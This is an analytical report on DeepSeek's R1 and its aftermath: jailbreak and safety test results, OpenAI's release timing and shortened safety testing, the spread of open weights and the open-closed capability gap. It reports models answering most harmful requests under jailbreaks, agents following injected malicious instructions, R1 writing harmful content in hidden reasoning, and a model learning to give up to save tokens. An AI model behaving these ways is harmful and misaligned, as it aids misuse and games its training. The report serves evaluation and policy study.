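R1 gave unsafe answers much more often when testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek added a safety report when it revised the paper for Nature, which published it that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The company wrote 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English, on subjects from drug trafficking to academic cheating. It asked them directly and then with jailbreaks, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4o judged unsafe.

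| Model | Direct questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1 without DeepSeek's filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| V3 without DeepSeek's filter | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |

The filter runs on DeepSeek's own service. It checks each conversation for certain keywords and sends suspicious conversations to V3, which reviews them so that the service can withdraw an unsafe answer. People who download R1 do not get this protection, and DeepSeek advised companies that offer the model to build something similar. The filter also raised the service's refusal rate on direct questions from 5.6% to 27.3%.

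The figures for the American models include any filters their developers use, so nobody can tell from them how o1's weights would have done alone. But V3, also without a filter, did much better than R1, and DeepSeek made both from the same base model. R1's weakness therefore probably came partly from its later training, not only from the missing filter.

R1 also scored lower for safety when DeepSeek showed its reasoning. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, R1 without the filter scored 58.0% with its reasoning hidden and 35.0% with it shown. R1 had apparently written harmful material in its reasoning but left it out of its answers. DeepSeek attributed R1's poor performance on this test to requests for copyrighted material, such as song lyrics. Reproducing copyrighted material is a real legal problem for a company, but it would be an odd reason to withhold a model's weights.

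On 30 September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing center within the US standards agency NIST, published its own evaluation of R1, a later version called R1-0528, and a newer DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI also tested agents, which are systems that use a model to carry out tasks on a computer. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the original R1 from January presumably did no better.

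CAISI did this work under a White House plan that called for evaluations of Chinese models, and the commerce secretary used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The government had a clear interest in an unflattering result. But DeepSeek, which had the opposite interest, also found in its own tests that jailbreaks usually worked on R1 when the filter was off.

Most of these tests measured whether a model would answer a harmful request, not whether its answer would help anyone cause harm. A model may answer a request for weapon-making instructions but get the chemistry wrong. CAISI came closer to measuring ability by giving the models hacking tasks. The best American model solved over 20% more of them than the best DeepSeek model. That result shows how the models compare, but not how much any of them would help a criminal who already has a search engine and older software.

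### What a rival could have learned in the first weeks

After R1's release in January, anyone could download a model about as good as o1 at math and contest programming, and DeepSeek could not monitor how they used it. A rival about to publish the weights of a similar model could reasonably make the counterfactual claim that doing so would add little in those areas. The claim would be weaker for a model with more knowledge than R1 or better performance on practical software work.

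The rival could also download R1, fine-tune away the refusals, and give it the same biology and hacking tests it gave its own unreleased models. If R1 did badly, its release would be no excuse for publishing a model that did well. If both did well, the rival would know that a dangerous capability was already public. That might excuse its own release, since the capability would be available anyway, but it would be no reason to think the capability was safe. Either way, the rival would have learned something unrelated to competition, though outsiders would need to see the results to know that.

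The lack of any reported disaster was much weaker evidence. In the invented case of Alder and Birch, three months without an attack lowered Alder's estimate of the danger from 50% to about 44%. On the same assumptions, with an attack equally likely in any week, three weeks without one would lower it only to about 49%. Even this small change depends on someone connecting an attack with R1, which might be difficult because criminals can run the model on their own computers.

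DeepSeek's decision to publish R1 was weak evidence that the model was safe, because DeepSeek had published no thorough safety tests. If other developers had assumed that R1 had passed such tests and copied the decision, they could have started an information cascade, in which each developer follows the others' choices and sets aside its own evidence. A developer whose private tests were worrying would have had no good reason to ignore them just because DeepSeek had published.

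Other developers could apply R1's published training recipe to stronger base models, so even a year without harm from R1 would have been limited evidence about the models that came after it.

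## Which American releases did R1 bring forward, and was safety testing cut?

Altman wrote on 27 January 2025 that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", but he did not name any. American developers launched at least ten notable models and products between R1's release on 20 January and the end of April. A large model takes months to train and prepare, so most of those that came out in February and March must have been well under way before R1's release. R1 could still have changed when they came out, who could use them, or how long their developers spent testing them.

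Showing that R1 brought a release forward requires a date the developer had set before 20 January and evidence that the developer then moved it earlier. Developers seldom announce such dates. In the table, "unknown" means the developer had given no public date before R1.

| Date (2025) | Release | Known before R1 | What happened after R1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | o3-mini (OpenAI) | Due around the end of January | Came out on time, but the press reported that OpenAI had moved the date up | Planned already, perhaps brought forward by days |
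| 2 February | Deep research (OpenAI) | No public date | Came out six days after Altman's post | Unknown |
| 5 February | Gemini 2.0 updates (Google) | Google had introduced the family in December | More sizes and wider access | Planned already |
| 17 February | Grok 3 (xAI) | Elon Musk had promised it for the end of 2024 | Came out about seven weeks late | Planned already |
| 24 February | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | No public date | Anthropic let users read its reasoning | Unknown |
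| 27 February | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | No public date | Altman said in mid-February that it was weeks away | Unknown |
| 25 March | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | No public date | Google released it first as an experimental model | Unknown |
| 5 April | Llama 4 (Meta) | Due in early 2025 | Came out in April | Planned already |
| 14 April | GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | No public date | Came out without a safety report | Unknown |
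| 16 April | o3 (OpenAI) | Due shortly after o3-mini | OpenAI canceled the separate release, then revived it | Altered, but later than planned |

R1 did not clearly bring forward any of the ten releases. o3-mini comes closest to a clear case, and its release is also the best documented publicly.

### Was o3-mini early?

OpenAI announced o3 and o3-mini, the successors to o1 and o1-mini, on 20 December 2024. Altman said outside researchers would test both models for safety before release. VentureBeat reported that he expected o3-mini by the end of January and o3 "shortly after that." On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, he thanked the researchers who had tested o3-mini and wrote that OpenAI had finalized a version and planned to ship it in about "a couple of weeks" (full post in Windows Central's *It's very good*, 2025). OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, exactly two weeks later.

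That same day, WIRED reported that OpenAI had brought o3-mini's release forward in response to R1, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025). DeepLearning.AI's *Reasoning in High Gear* noted that OpenAI maintained it had kept to its original schedule. Before the launch, BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* had pointed out that a release at the end of January would be on schedule and not necessarily related to R1.

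Both accounts could be true. Altman could have promised o3-mini in "a couple of weeks" while OpenAI's staff worked toward a slightly later date, and R1 may have led the company to meet a deadline it would otherwise have missed. But R1 probably changed the release date only slightly. If "a couple of weeks" could mean up to three, the deadline was 7 February, and R1 would have brought o3-mini forward by a week at most, unless OpenAI was heading for a longer, unannounced delay.

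OpenAI had also finalized o3-mini before R1 was public, and the outside researchers had already done the work that Altman thanked them for. R1 could therefore have shortened only any checks that remained between the final version and the launch. OpenAI (2025) wrote in its announcement that it had used the same approach to safety tests and external red-teaming (paying or inviting outsiders to attack a model and report what goes wrong) for o3-mini as for o1. Based on the tests, OpenAI rated o3-mini a medium risk for autonomous misuse because of its coding ability, the first of its models to get that rating. Its safety framework at the time allowed it to release models rated medium.

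OpenAI's announcement of o3-mini did not mention R1 or DeepSeek. It emphasized low cost and speed, and for safety it relied on OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI could have played down the risk of o3-mini by arguing that it added little in math and coding to what anyone could already download. R1 was about as good as o1 in math and contest programming, and o3-mini, at its medium reasoning setting, matched o1 in math, coding and science.

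The argument that the capability was already public would have been harder to make for practical software work, because whether o3-mini outperformed R1 depended on the tools it used. On SWE-bench Verified, o3-mini solved 39% of the problems with a publicly available set of tools and 61% with OpenAI's own. R1 had solved 49.2% in DeepSeek's tests.

When OpenAI's executives mentioned DeepSeek that week, they talked about competition. Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025) reports that Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, told CNBC the day before the launch that "our mission is to make sure the U.S. wins this race." In a question-and-answer session on Reddit, someone asked Altman whether DeepSeek had changed his plans. He called R1 a very good model and expected OpenAI to keep "less of a lead than we did in previous years," Fortune (2025) reported.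 The question was partly about open weights, which OpenAI published later that year. Neither man claimed he had learned anything from R1 about how dangerous such models were.

### Free reasoning and visible reasoning

R1 probably affected who could use OpenAI's models, and what they saw, more than it affected release dates. Before R1, OpenAI had kept its reasoning models for paying customers. After Altman's post of 17 January, Windows Central wrote that it was unclear whether free users would get the o3 models. DeepSeek then put R1 in a free app, and on 23 January Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini too (TechRadar, *ChatGPT o3-mini will be free for all*, 2025).

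Altman made this announcement four days before DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in the American App Store, and before technology shares fell. If R1 prompted it, OpenAI was reacting to the model itself or to what developers were writing about it, rather than to the wider public attention that followed. Altman had also promised wider access to OpenAI's new agent by 29 January, according to Business Today's *OpenAI rolls out o3-mini AI model for free and paid ChatGPT users* (2025). When o3-mini came out, OpenAI raised the daily limit on two of its paid plans from 50 messages with o1-mini to 150 with the new model.

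OpenAI might have given free users access to o3-mini even without R1. It had designed the model to be cheap to run and, by its own count, had cut its per-token prices by 95% since GPT-4. But it first promised free access three days after R1's release, so R1 is at least a plausible cause.

Whatever the motive, giving free users o3-mini was fairly easy to defend on grounds of risk, because someone who wanted free help from a reasoning model could already get it from R1, with weaker safeguards and no monitoring.

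Showing people the model's reasoning was more complicated, because OpenAI had deliberately hidden it. Willison (2024) described the hidden reasoning tokens in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* when o1 first appeared. Users saw only a summary of what the model had written before its answer, and OpenAI threatened to ban people who tried to extract the rest. Jackson (2025) noted in *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* that OpenAI had given competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the reasoning.

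DeepSeek's app showed all of R1's reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and QwQ, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had already shown theirs, but many more people saw R1's. Within about a week of o3-mini's launch, OpenAI began showing users a fuller account of that model's reasoning.

OpenAI told TechRadar, in *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*, that users had said seeing the reasoning helped them make decisions and trust the answers, but did not mention DeepSeek. User demand and competition from DeepSeek are hard to separate as explanations, because R1 had already shown users its reasoning. Days earlier, the TechRadar editor who reported the change had complained that o3-mini showed so little of its reasoning compared with DeepSeek.

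R1 also gave OpenAI a reason to keep its models' reasoning hidden. Rivals can train their own models on that reasoning, a form of distillation. OpenAI was then working with Microsoft to identify two accounts it believed had distilled its models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's o3-mini is here and available to all users*. Weil wrote on Reddit that "showing all chain of thought leads to competitive distillation" but that users wanted to see it, so OpenAI would look for a balance.

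OpenAI chose to show users a rewritten version of o3-mini's reasoning. After the model reasoned through a question, it reviewed the raw text, removed anything unsafe, simplified complicated ideas and translated the result for people who used another language. Some users complained that this was still only a summary. But the safety step had a real purpose, as DeepSeek later found in tests that R1 without its filter scored much worse for safety when people could see its reasoning than when they could not. OpenAI had copied part of what people liked about R1 without publishing the raw text that caused this problem.

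Of the changes in those three months, this one shows R1's influence most clearly. OpenAI had a firm policy before R1 and moved closer to DeepSeek's practice within three weeks of its release. OpenAI still hid the raw reasoning, so it gave no sign of having found it safer than it had thought.

### Deep research, Llama 4 and o3

OpenAI launched deep research on Sunday 2 February. The agent spends tens of minutes searching the web and writing a report on a question. OpenAI built it on the full o3 model, which people outside the company could not yet use any other way. OpenAI offered it first to Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month (*Introducing deep research*, 2025).

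The Washington Times (2025) called deep research OpenAI's answer to DeepSeek. The timing is consistent with Altman's post, but also with an ordinary launch that happened to fall in the same week. OpenAI could hardly have built such an agent in the six days after the post, so R1 could have affected only the release date, and OpenAI had never announced one. Google was another obvious rival, having launched a similar product with the same name in December, as *Agents Go Deep*, another DeepLearning.AI article, pointed out.

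OpenAI's deep research also prompted other releases. It scored 67.36% on GAIA, a test of questions that a language model has trouble answering without extra tools, a little above the previous record of 63.64%. A Hugging Face project tried to reproduce OpenAI's work in 24 hours and reached 55.15% with an agent, software that directed an existing model, rather than by training a new one. Part of what made deep research useful was therefore open to anyone almost at once, although OpenAI had published no weights. A developer assessing what was already public in February 2025 would have had to count agents like this one as well as the models they ran on.

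Meta had more reason to hurry than most of R1's rivals, because R1 threatened its place as the leading publisher of open weights. Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025) listed Meta among the companies DeepSeek had alarmed. But in October 2024 Zuckerberg had told investors to expect the first Llama 4 models early in 2025. Meta released two of them, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April, no earlier than he had suggested.

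The new models were more like DeepSeek's in that they used only some of their parameters for each token. Maverick uses 17 billion of its 400 billion, whereas the largest Llama 3.1 used all 405 billion. But DeepSeek had already published this kind of design with V3 in December, and Mistral had used it for Mixtral a year before that. R1's main contribution was a way to train a model to reason, and neither Scout nor Maverick was a reasoning model when it came out. Meta may have studied R1 closely in those eleven weeks, but Llama 4 shows little sign of that contribution.

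The release of o3 is the best evidence against the idea that R1 sped everything up. The December plan was to release it soon after o3-mini. In February Altman said OpenAI would include it in a later system, GPT-5, and not release it separately. He reversed this in April, and o3 came out on 16 April, eleven weeks after o3-mini. OpenAI had already let some customers use o3 through deep research, so R1 may have affected how they first got it, but the separate release came later than planned.

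### Was safety testing cut?

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the tests had also become less thorough, with fewer resources and less time for reducing risks, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reported. Testers had six months to work on GPT-4, which came out in 2023, but some now had less than a week. One current tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, called this "reckless" and thought OpenAI should be growing more cautious.

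Asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's safety framework, which OpenAI updated on 15 April. The new version included a rule on what OpenAI might do if a rival released a dangerous model. OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). A safety framework does not show how long testers had to run any tests it requires.

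Eight people are enough to make the report credible, even though they were anonymous. It is harder to say how much safety OpenAI lost. Automated tests can do in days some of what once took people weeks, and a small update to an existing model needs less testing time than GPT-4 did. But some dangerous abilities appear only after a tester has worked with a model for a long time, combined it with other tools or fine-tuned it. A tester with only a few days will tend to run existing tests and have little time to invent new ones.

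Testers' time with the final version also matters more than the time between a model's announcement and its release. o3 came out almost four months after its announcement, but its developers could keep changing it during that time, and a test of an early version may miss something that later training adds. So the long delay does not contradict the testers' complaint.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April, three days after the Financial Times report, without a system card, the document in which the company usually describes a model's safety tests. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was not a frontier model.

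This explanation resembles the claim that a capability is already public, except that OpenAI was comparing the new model with its own earlier models. If GPT-4.1 had no dangerous capabilities that OpenAI's released models lacked, another long report would have told people little. The comparison was also fair in that it set one closed model against others. But outsiders needed test results to check it, because a model that is weaker overall can still be better at one dangerous task. OpenAI could have settled the matter by publishing a short table of GPT-4.1's scores beside those of its earlier models.

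### Did R1 cause the cuts?

There is little evidence that R1 led to the shorter tests. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) attributed the cuts to OpenAI's wish to stay competitive, particularly against open-weight models from companies like DeepSeek. But TechBriefly was summarizing what the same eight people had said, and it gave no example of a test that OpenAI shortened because of R1. City AM, drawing on the same Financial Times report, described a race against Google, Meta and xAI and did not name DeepSeek.

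OpenAI also appears to have been in a hurry before R1. According to SiliconANGLE, WIRED's sources said that OpenAI had traded some "experimental rigor" for speed when it launched o1 in September 2024, though that remark was about research and engineering and may not apply to safety tests. The schedule for o3-mini is more direct evidence. OpenAI announced the model on 20 December and had a final version by 17 January, so outside researchers who joined after the announcement had at most four weeks, including the holidays, which was far less time than GPT-4's testers had. OpenAI had set that schedule a month before anyone could download R1.

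R1 may have worsened an existing trend toward shorter safety testing. Checking this would require knowing when testers got access to each model released before and after R1 came out on 20 January, and comparing models of similar size and ability. If testing times had been falling steadily since 2023, R1 would explain little. A sudden drop in February would be stronger evidence that R1 had an effect, though Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both released that month, also put pressure on OpenAI.

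People in the reports of April 2025 described less time for testing in general, which is what one would expect if the release dates came first. No one described OpenAI dropping particular tests because of what it had learned from R1. If R1 had shown OpenAI that reasoning models were less dangerous than it had feared, OpenAI might have had a reason to drop some tests. That lesson would have applied to abilities R1 shared with OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI could have named the tests it no longer thought necessary.

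Shorter tests also tell a developer less about its own model. Suppose that Alder, the company from the earlier example, thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous. Two months of testing would catch a dangerous model 80% of the time, a week would catch it 30% of the time, and neither would flag a safe model as dangerous. If the model passes, Alder can truthfully announce that it passed its safety tests, whichever test was used, but Alder's estimate of the danger should fall to about 5% after the long test (0.04 divided by 0.84) and only to about 15% after the short one (0.14 divided by 0.94).

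Because Alder learns so little from its short test, it has more reason to look at what its rivals are doing. But if they are rushing too, their releases are weak evidence, and an information cascade becomes more likely.

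## Why did open weights spread, first in China and then back to the West?

The first Chinese models announced alongside or soon after R1 did not have public weights. Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing, announced its reasoning model k1.5 on the same day as R1, so R1 cannot have prompted it. Alibaba launched Qwen2.5-Max before the end of January. R1 may have hurried that launch, but Alibaba could not have trained a large model in so few days. R1's effect on Chinese developers appeared later, in how they released their next models.

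### Which companies changed their policy

Several Chinese companies were publishing weights before R1. Alibaba had done so since 2023, which is why DeepSeek could use Qwen models for its distilled versions of R1. Tencent published a large model in November 2024, and MiniMax, a startup in Shanghai, published one days before R1. Alibaba's release of Qwen3 with open weights in April 2025 continued its existing policy.

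Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead of open ones. But in February 2025, less than a month after R1's release, Baidu promised to open its next ERNIE models, and it published them at the end of June. Li told investors that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that opening its best models would help people adopt them, a reason that had nothing to do with danger.

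Moonshot had offered its main models only through its own service until July 2025, when it published Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, had published small models for years but kept its best ones closed. It published its flagship, GLM-4.5, the same month. R1 is a plausible cause of both decisions, but by then Alibaba, Baidu and MiniMax were also giving models away, and a closed Chinese model had to compete with all of them.

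The table shows some of the main releases from the rest of 2025, with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single number. The research group Epoch AI produces the index.

| Date (2025) | Model | Developer | Weights | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | R1, updated version | DeepSeek | Open | 142.2 |
| 25 July | Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | Alibaba | Open | 145.8 |
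| 24 September | Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | Closed | 144.9 |
| 30 September | GLM-4.6 | Zhipu | Open | 141.4 |
| 6 November | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | Open, with restrictions on use | 145.6 |
| 1 December | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | Open | 146.5 |
| 22 December | GLM-4.7 | Zhipu | Open | 144.6 |

Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed even though it scored no higher than a model whose weights it had published two months earlier. The score is uncertain, but it doesn't suggest that Alibaba was withholding a dangerous capability. Alibaba sells cloud services, so it had an ordinary commercial reason to offer one model only on its own servers.

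### Why Chinese developers published

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that publishing earned the company respect and helped it attract talented people. He saw publishing more as a matter of culture than of business.

Competitors have offered other explanations. *海外开源模型重新提速* (褚, 2026), a Chinese article on new Western open models, collected the views of Misha Laskin, who runs the American startup Reflection AI, and Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral. Laskin pointed out that the United States once had the strongest open models, with Llama 3. But American customers mostly paid for access to closed services, so Meta and others had little commercial reason to keep giving their best work away. He thought Chinese companies were driven largely by the industrial and strategic value of having their own open-weight ecosystem, since until recently they had earned little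 from their models.

Mensch gave more practical reasons for the speed of Chinese progress. He said the leading Chinese laboratories have more computing power than Mistral, though less than the largest American companies, and use as much of the internet's data as they can. Both men were explaining why rivals had beaten them, so their accounts are weaker evidence about motives than Li's remark to his investors.

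China's shortage of advanced chips probably also mattered. A company with few chips cannot serve the whole world from its own data centers, but if it publishes the weights, foreign customers can run the model on hardware they own or rent. They also don't have to send their data to China, which many would refuse to do.

A company can publish its models and still make money. In October 2026 DeepSeek also released the software it uses to run its models. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) cites estimates that up to 90% of DeepSeek's revenue from selling tokens is gross profit. If those estimates are right, DeepSeek can compete with other hosts of its own models and still do well.

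Government policy has so far favored open weights too. That month China's commerce ministry proposed that companies get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. According to Brand and Lambert, the proposal would approve open-source technology automatically, although some observers worried that Beijing could later use the same system to tighten control. The 2026 proposal suggests that the government did not regret the decisions made in 2025, though it came too late to explain them.

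None of these reasons concerns catastrophic risk. No leading Chinese developer appears to have defended a release in 2025 by arguing that a dangerous capability was already public, or by citing rivals' releases as evidence that its own was safe. Some did address safety. Zhipu had signed the voluntary commitments that governments and companies agreed in Seoul in 2024, and DeepSeek published safety tests of R1 in September 2025.

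Chinese law gave companies little reason to argue that a capability was already public. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found that China's rules for generative AI applied to open and closed models alike, but dealt mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less emphasis on testing advanced models for unexpected abilities. If a company is asked whether its model produces banned political content, it gains nothing by pointing out that someone else's published model can help with a virus.

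The argument that a capability is "already out there" is therefore mainly a Western one, at least as an argument about danger. A developer needs it once it has named a capability as a reason to withhold a model, or once a regulator has asked about one. Many American developers were in that position by 2025, but most Chinese developers were not and could publish without justifying an exception.

### Washington and Nvidia

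In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which described open models as geostrategically valuable because businesses and researchers around the world might adopt them as standards. The plan left developers to decide whether to release weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss two weeks later.

A year later, the industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* applied a similar competitive claim to the United States. It argued that the world would judge American leadership by whether the country built an open ecosystem that reached every part of the economy, not by a single frontier model.

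Nvidia signed that letter and has published a family of open models called Nemotron. It earns most of its money from chips, which anyone running an open model needs, so it can profit from a model it gives away. Brand and Lambert reported that Nvidia releases most of Nemotron's training data along with the weights, which few developers do. The payments firm Ramp and the accounting firm EY are tuning the models to handle financial documents, according to PYMNTS.

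Nvidia's Nemotron is an American alternative to Chinese models, but Nvidia has long relied heavily on DeepSeek's models to train it. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek and its models in purchases by civilian federal agencies. Brand and Lambert could not tell whether the order would also cover American models trained on DeepSeek's outputs. If it did, it might exclude some of the models that the US government had hoped would replace DeepSeek's.

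### Reflection and Beam

Two former Google DeepMind researchers, Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded Reflection in 2024 to build software that could write programs on its own. They expected other Western companies to keep publishing strong models that Reflection could build on. According to 褚, the founders say DeepSeek-V3 changed their plans. Chinese open models were advancing quickly and no comparable Western model appeared, so they decided to train one.

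V3 came out in December 2024, a month before R1, so on the founders' account R1 was not the turning point. They gave that account almost two years later. Reflection AI's *Building Frontier Open Intelligence* (2025), which announced that the company had raised $2 billion, did not mention DeepSeek but warned that a handful of closed laboratories would otherwise control AI. The two explanations are compatible, since a company can worry about closed American laboratories and also notice that China is supplying the alternative.

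Reflection took a long time to produce its model, and repeatedly told people to expect one "later this year". It unveiled Beam on 5 October 2026 and promised to release the weights later that month. CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models* presented Beam as an attempt to compete with cheaper models such as DeepSeek and Kimi. The forecasting company FutureSearch had predicted in August that a release would most likely come around January 2027.

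This time Reflection did publish the weights, on 16 October, under the Apache 2.0 license, which allows commercial use (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). Meta had released an open model the day before, but Reflection had already promised a release that month, so Meta's launch probably made little difference. Reflection released Beam in response to Chinese competition, but it was not a fast-follow release in the usual sense.

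Beam was a substantial training effort of its own, not a cheap imitation of DeepSeek. It has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. Its last stage of training, reinforcement learning, used about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips for four weeks. In that time the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks, and Reflection penalized it for using unnecessary tokens. Antonoglou told Marshall that a model trained this way can easily learn to give up, because doing nothing uses the fewest tokens. Reflection responded by training Beam for much longer, until it learned to be brief and still solve the problem.

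Beam still trailed the best Chinese models. Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) reports that Beam scored 44.4 on DeepSWE, a test of programming by agents. That was about the same as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 at 44.0 but far below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 74.2. Reflection could therefore make a fairly strong argument that releasing Beam added little risk in coding, since anyone who wanted to misuse an open model for that could already download a better one.

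But its founders mostly argued that open models get more safety scrutiny. Laskin told interviewers that a closed laboratory has only a few hundred safety researchers, whereas hundreds of thousands of people could look for flaws in an open model. He compared this with open-source software, where many readers find bugs that a few would miss. The comparison works better for finding flaws than for fixing them, because people who want to exploit a flaw can keep the old weights. The discovery therefore mainly helps whoever trains the next model.

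Antonoglou argued that AI systems will increasingly have to catch other AI systems that misbehave, and that having many models and suppliers would avoid a single point of failure. Both founders accepted a limit, and Laskin said that above some level of danger, industry and government should decide together how a company may release a model and whether to control access to it. The limit would matter most if Reflection specified that level before it had a model that reached it.

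Reflection was still running its final safety tests when it announced Beam. It had trained a separate version of the model for safety, then used distillation to combine that version with the main one. It planned to publish the test results with the weights and to release the tests so other developers could use them.

### Mistral's late October release

Mistral had been publishing weights since 2023, so it did not get the idea from R1. It had, however, lost its place among the leaders. In September 2026 an interviewer noted that Mistral's models had dropped out of the top 20 on one ranking and asked Mensch whether America and China had left the company behind. He replied that a new model was coming soon.

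Mistral opened a preview of that model, Large 4, on 6 October, the day after Reflection unveiled Beam. Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters, and Mistral trained it from scratch on roughly 3,800 Nvidia chips in Europe. Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*, reported that the weights were due on 27 October. They reached Hugging Face on 29 October, the date on merve's (2026) announcement, *Welcome Le Chonk*, which uses Mistral's nickname for the model.

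Mistral gave the model three more weeks of reinforcement learning between the preview and the release of the weights, and reported that its score on one test of command-line work rose from 28% to 41%. A safety test of the preview would therefore have missed whatever the model learned in those weeks. Mistral reran at least one set of tests and found that the final version refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, compared with about 95% for the preview. It called this the highest rate it had measured among open models. The figure applies to the model as published, before anyone has fine-tuned it.

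Mistral also advertised Large 4's skill at finding and repairing security flaws. The testing company Artificial Analysis scored Large 4 at 51% on an index of such work, below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57% and a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi at 56%. Mistral used these scores to attract customers who defend networks, although a developer worried about criticism could have used them to show that stronger tools were already public.

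Its main argument was about sovereignty. Mensch thinks European companies should neither depend on a foreign supplier's willingness to keep serving them nor build on another country's models. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 that June made his point about suppliers easier to believe. But the sovereignty argument is for a European model that companies can control, and it would apply equally to a model with no dangerous abilities.

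### How many people use open models

Open weights, especially Chinese ones, seem to have spread widely by the autumn of 2026. 褚 reported that Chinese models made up about 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the previous year, more than American models. On a service run by the web company Vercel, which passes developers' requests to many different models, open-weight models handled 56% of tokens in August, up from less than 10% the previous December.

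Downloads are a rough measure of use. One company may download a model many times while setting up new machines, and another may download it once and use it for a year. Download counts also combine models of very different abilities. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models in July 2025 were about 400 times as large as others. A high Chinese share of downloads could come partly from small models that nobody would call dangerous.

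The Vercel figure measures actual use, but only by one company's customers, who are mostly software developers. It also counts tokens, not money or finished tasks. In Marshall's example, one model uses 30,000 tokens to fix a bug and another uses 10,000. If each fixed the same number of bugs, the first would account for three-quarters of the tokens. Some of the rise on Vercel could therefore reflect wordier models, or cheap ones that customers use for bulk work, though a jump from under 10% to 56% in eight months is too large to dismiss.

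Neither figure includes people who run a model privately for criminal purposes, the users who matter most to an argument about marginal risk.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The lag between open and closed models shows roughly how long a new capability stays behind a developer's safeguards. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, on Epoch's index. Epoch's October 2025 estimate was three months, or about 7 points.

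The usual way to turn scores into months is to take an open model and look for the first closed model that did at least as well. In a simple version by yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the calculation is

gap = D − T

where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached the same score. On the Artificial Analysis index that this version used, GLM-5.2 had matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. But Anthropic's Fable 5 was already well ahead of both, with a score of 60 against GLM-5.2's 51. The gap shows how old the matched capability is, and gives no date by which open models will reach the current frontier.

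Small differences in scores can also change the estimated lag a lot. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so the formula gives a lag of about five months. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025. If Kimi's true score were just under 150, it would be matched with GPT-5 instead, and the lag would be more than eight months. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so both lags are possible. An average over several models is steadier, but the difference between three months and four is too small to show that open models are falling behind.

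The UK's AI Security Institute measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, only for hacking, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner problems to ones that usually need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as two closed models from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed its closest match by five months.

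AISI also tested the models in a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The two kinds of test together give AISI's range of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI trusts the network results less because it had fewer networks than tasks and nobody defended the simulated networks.

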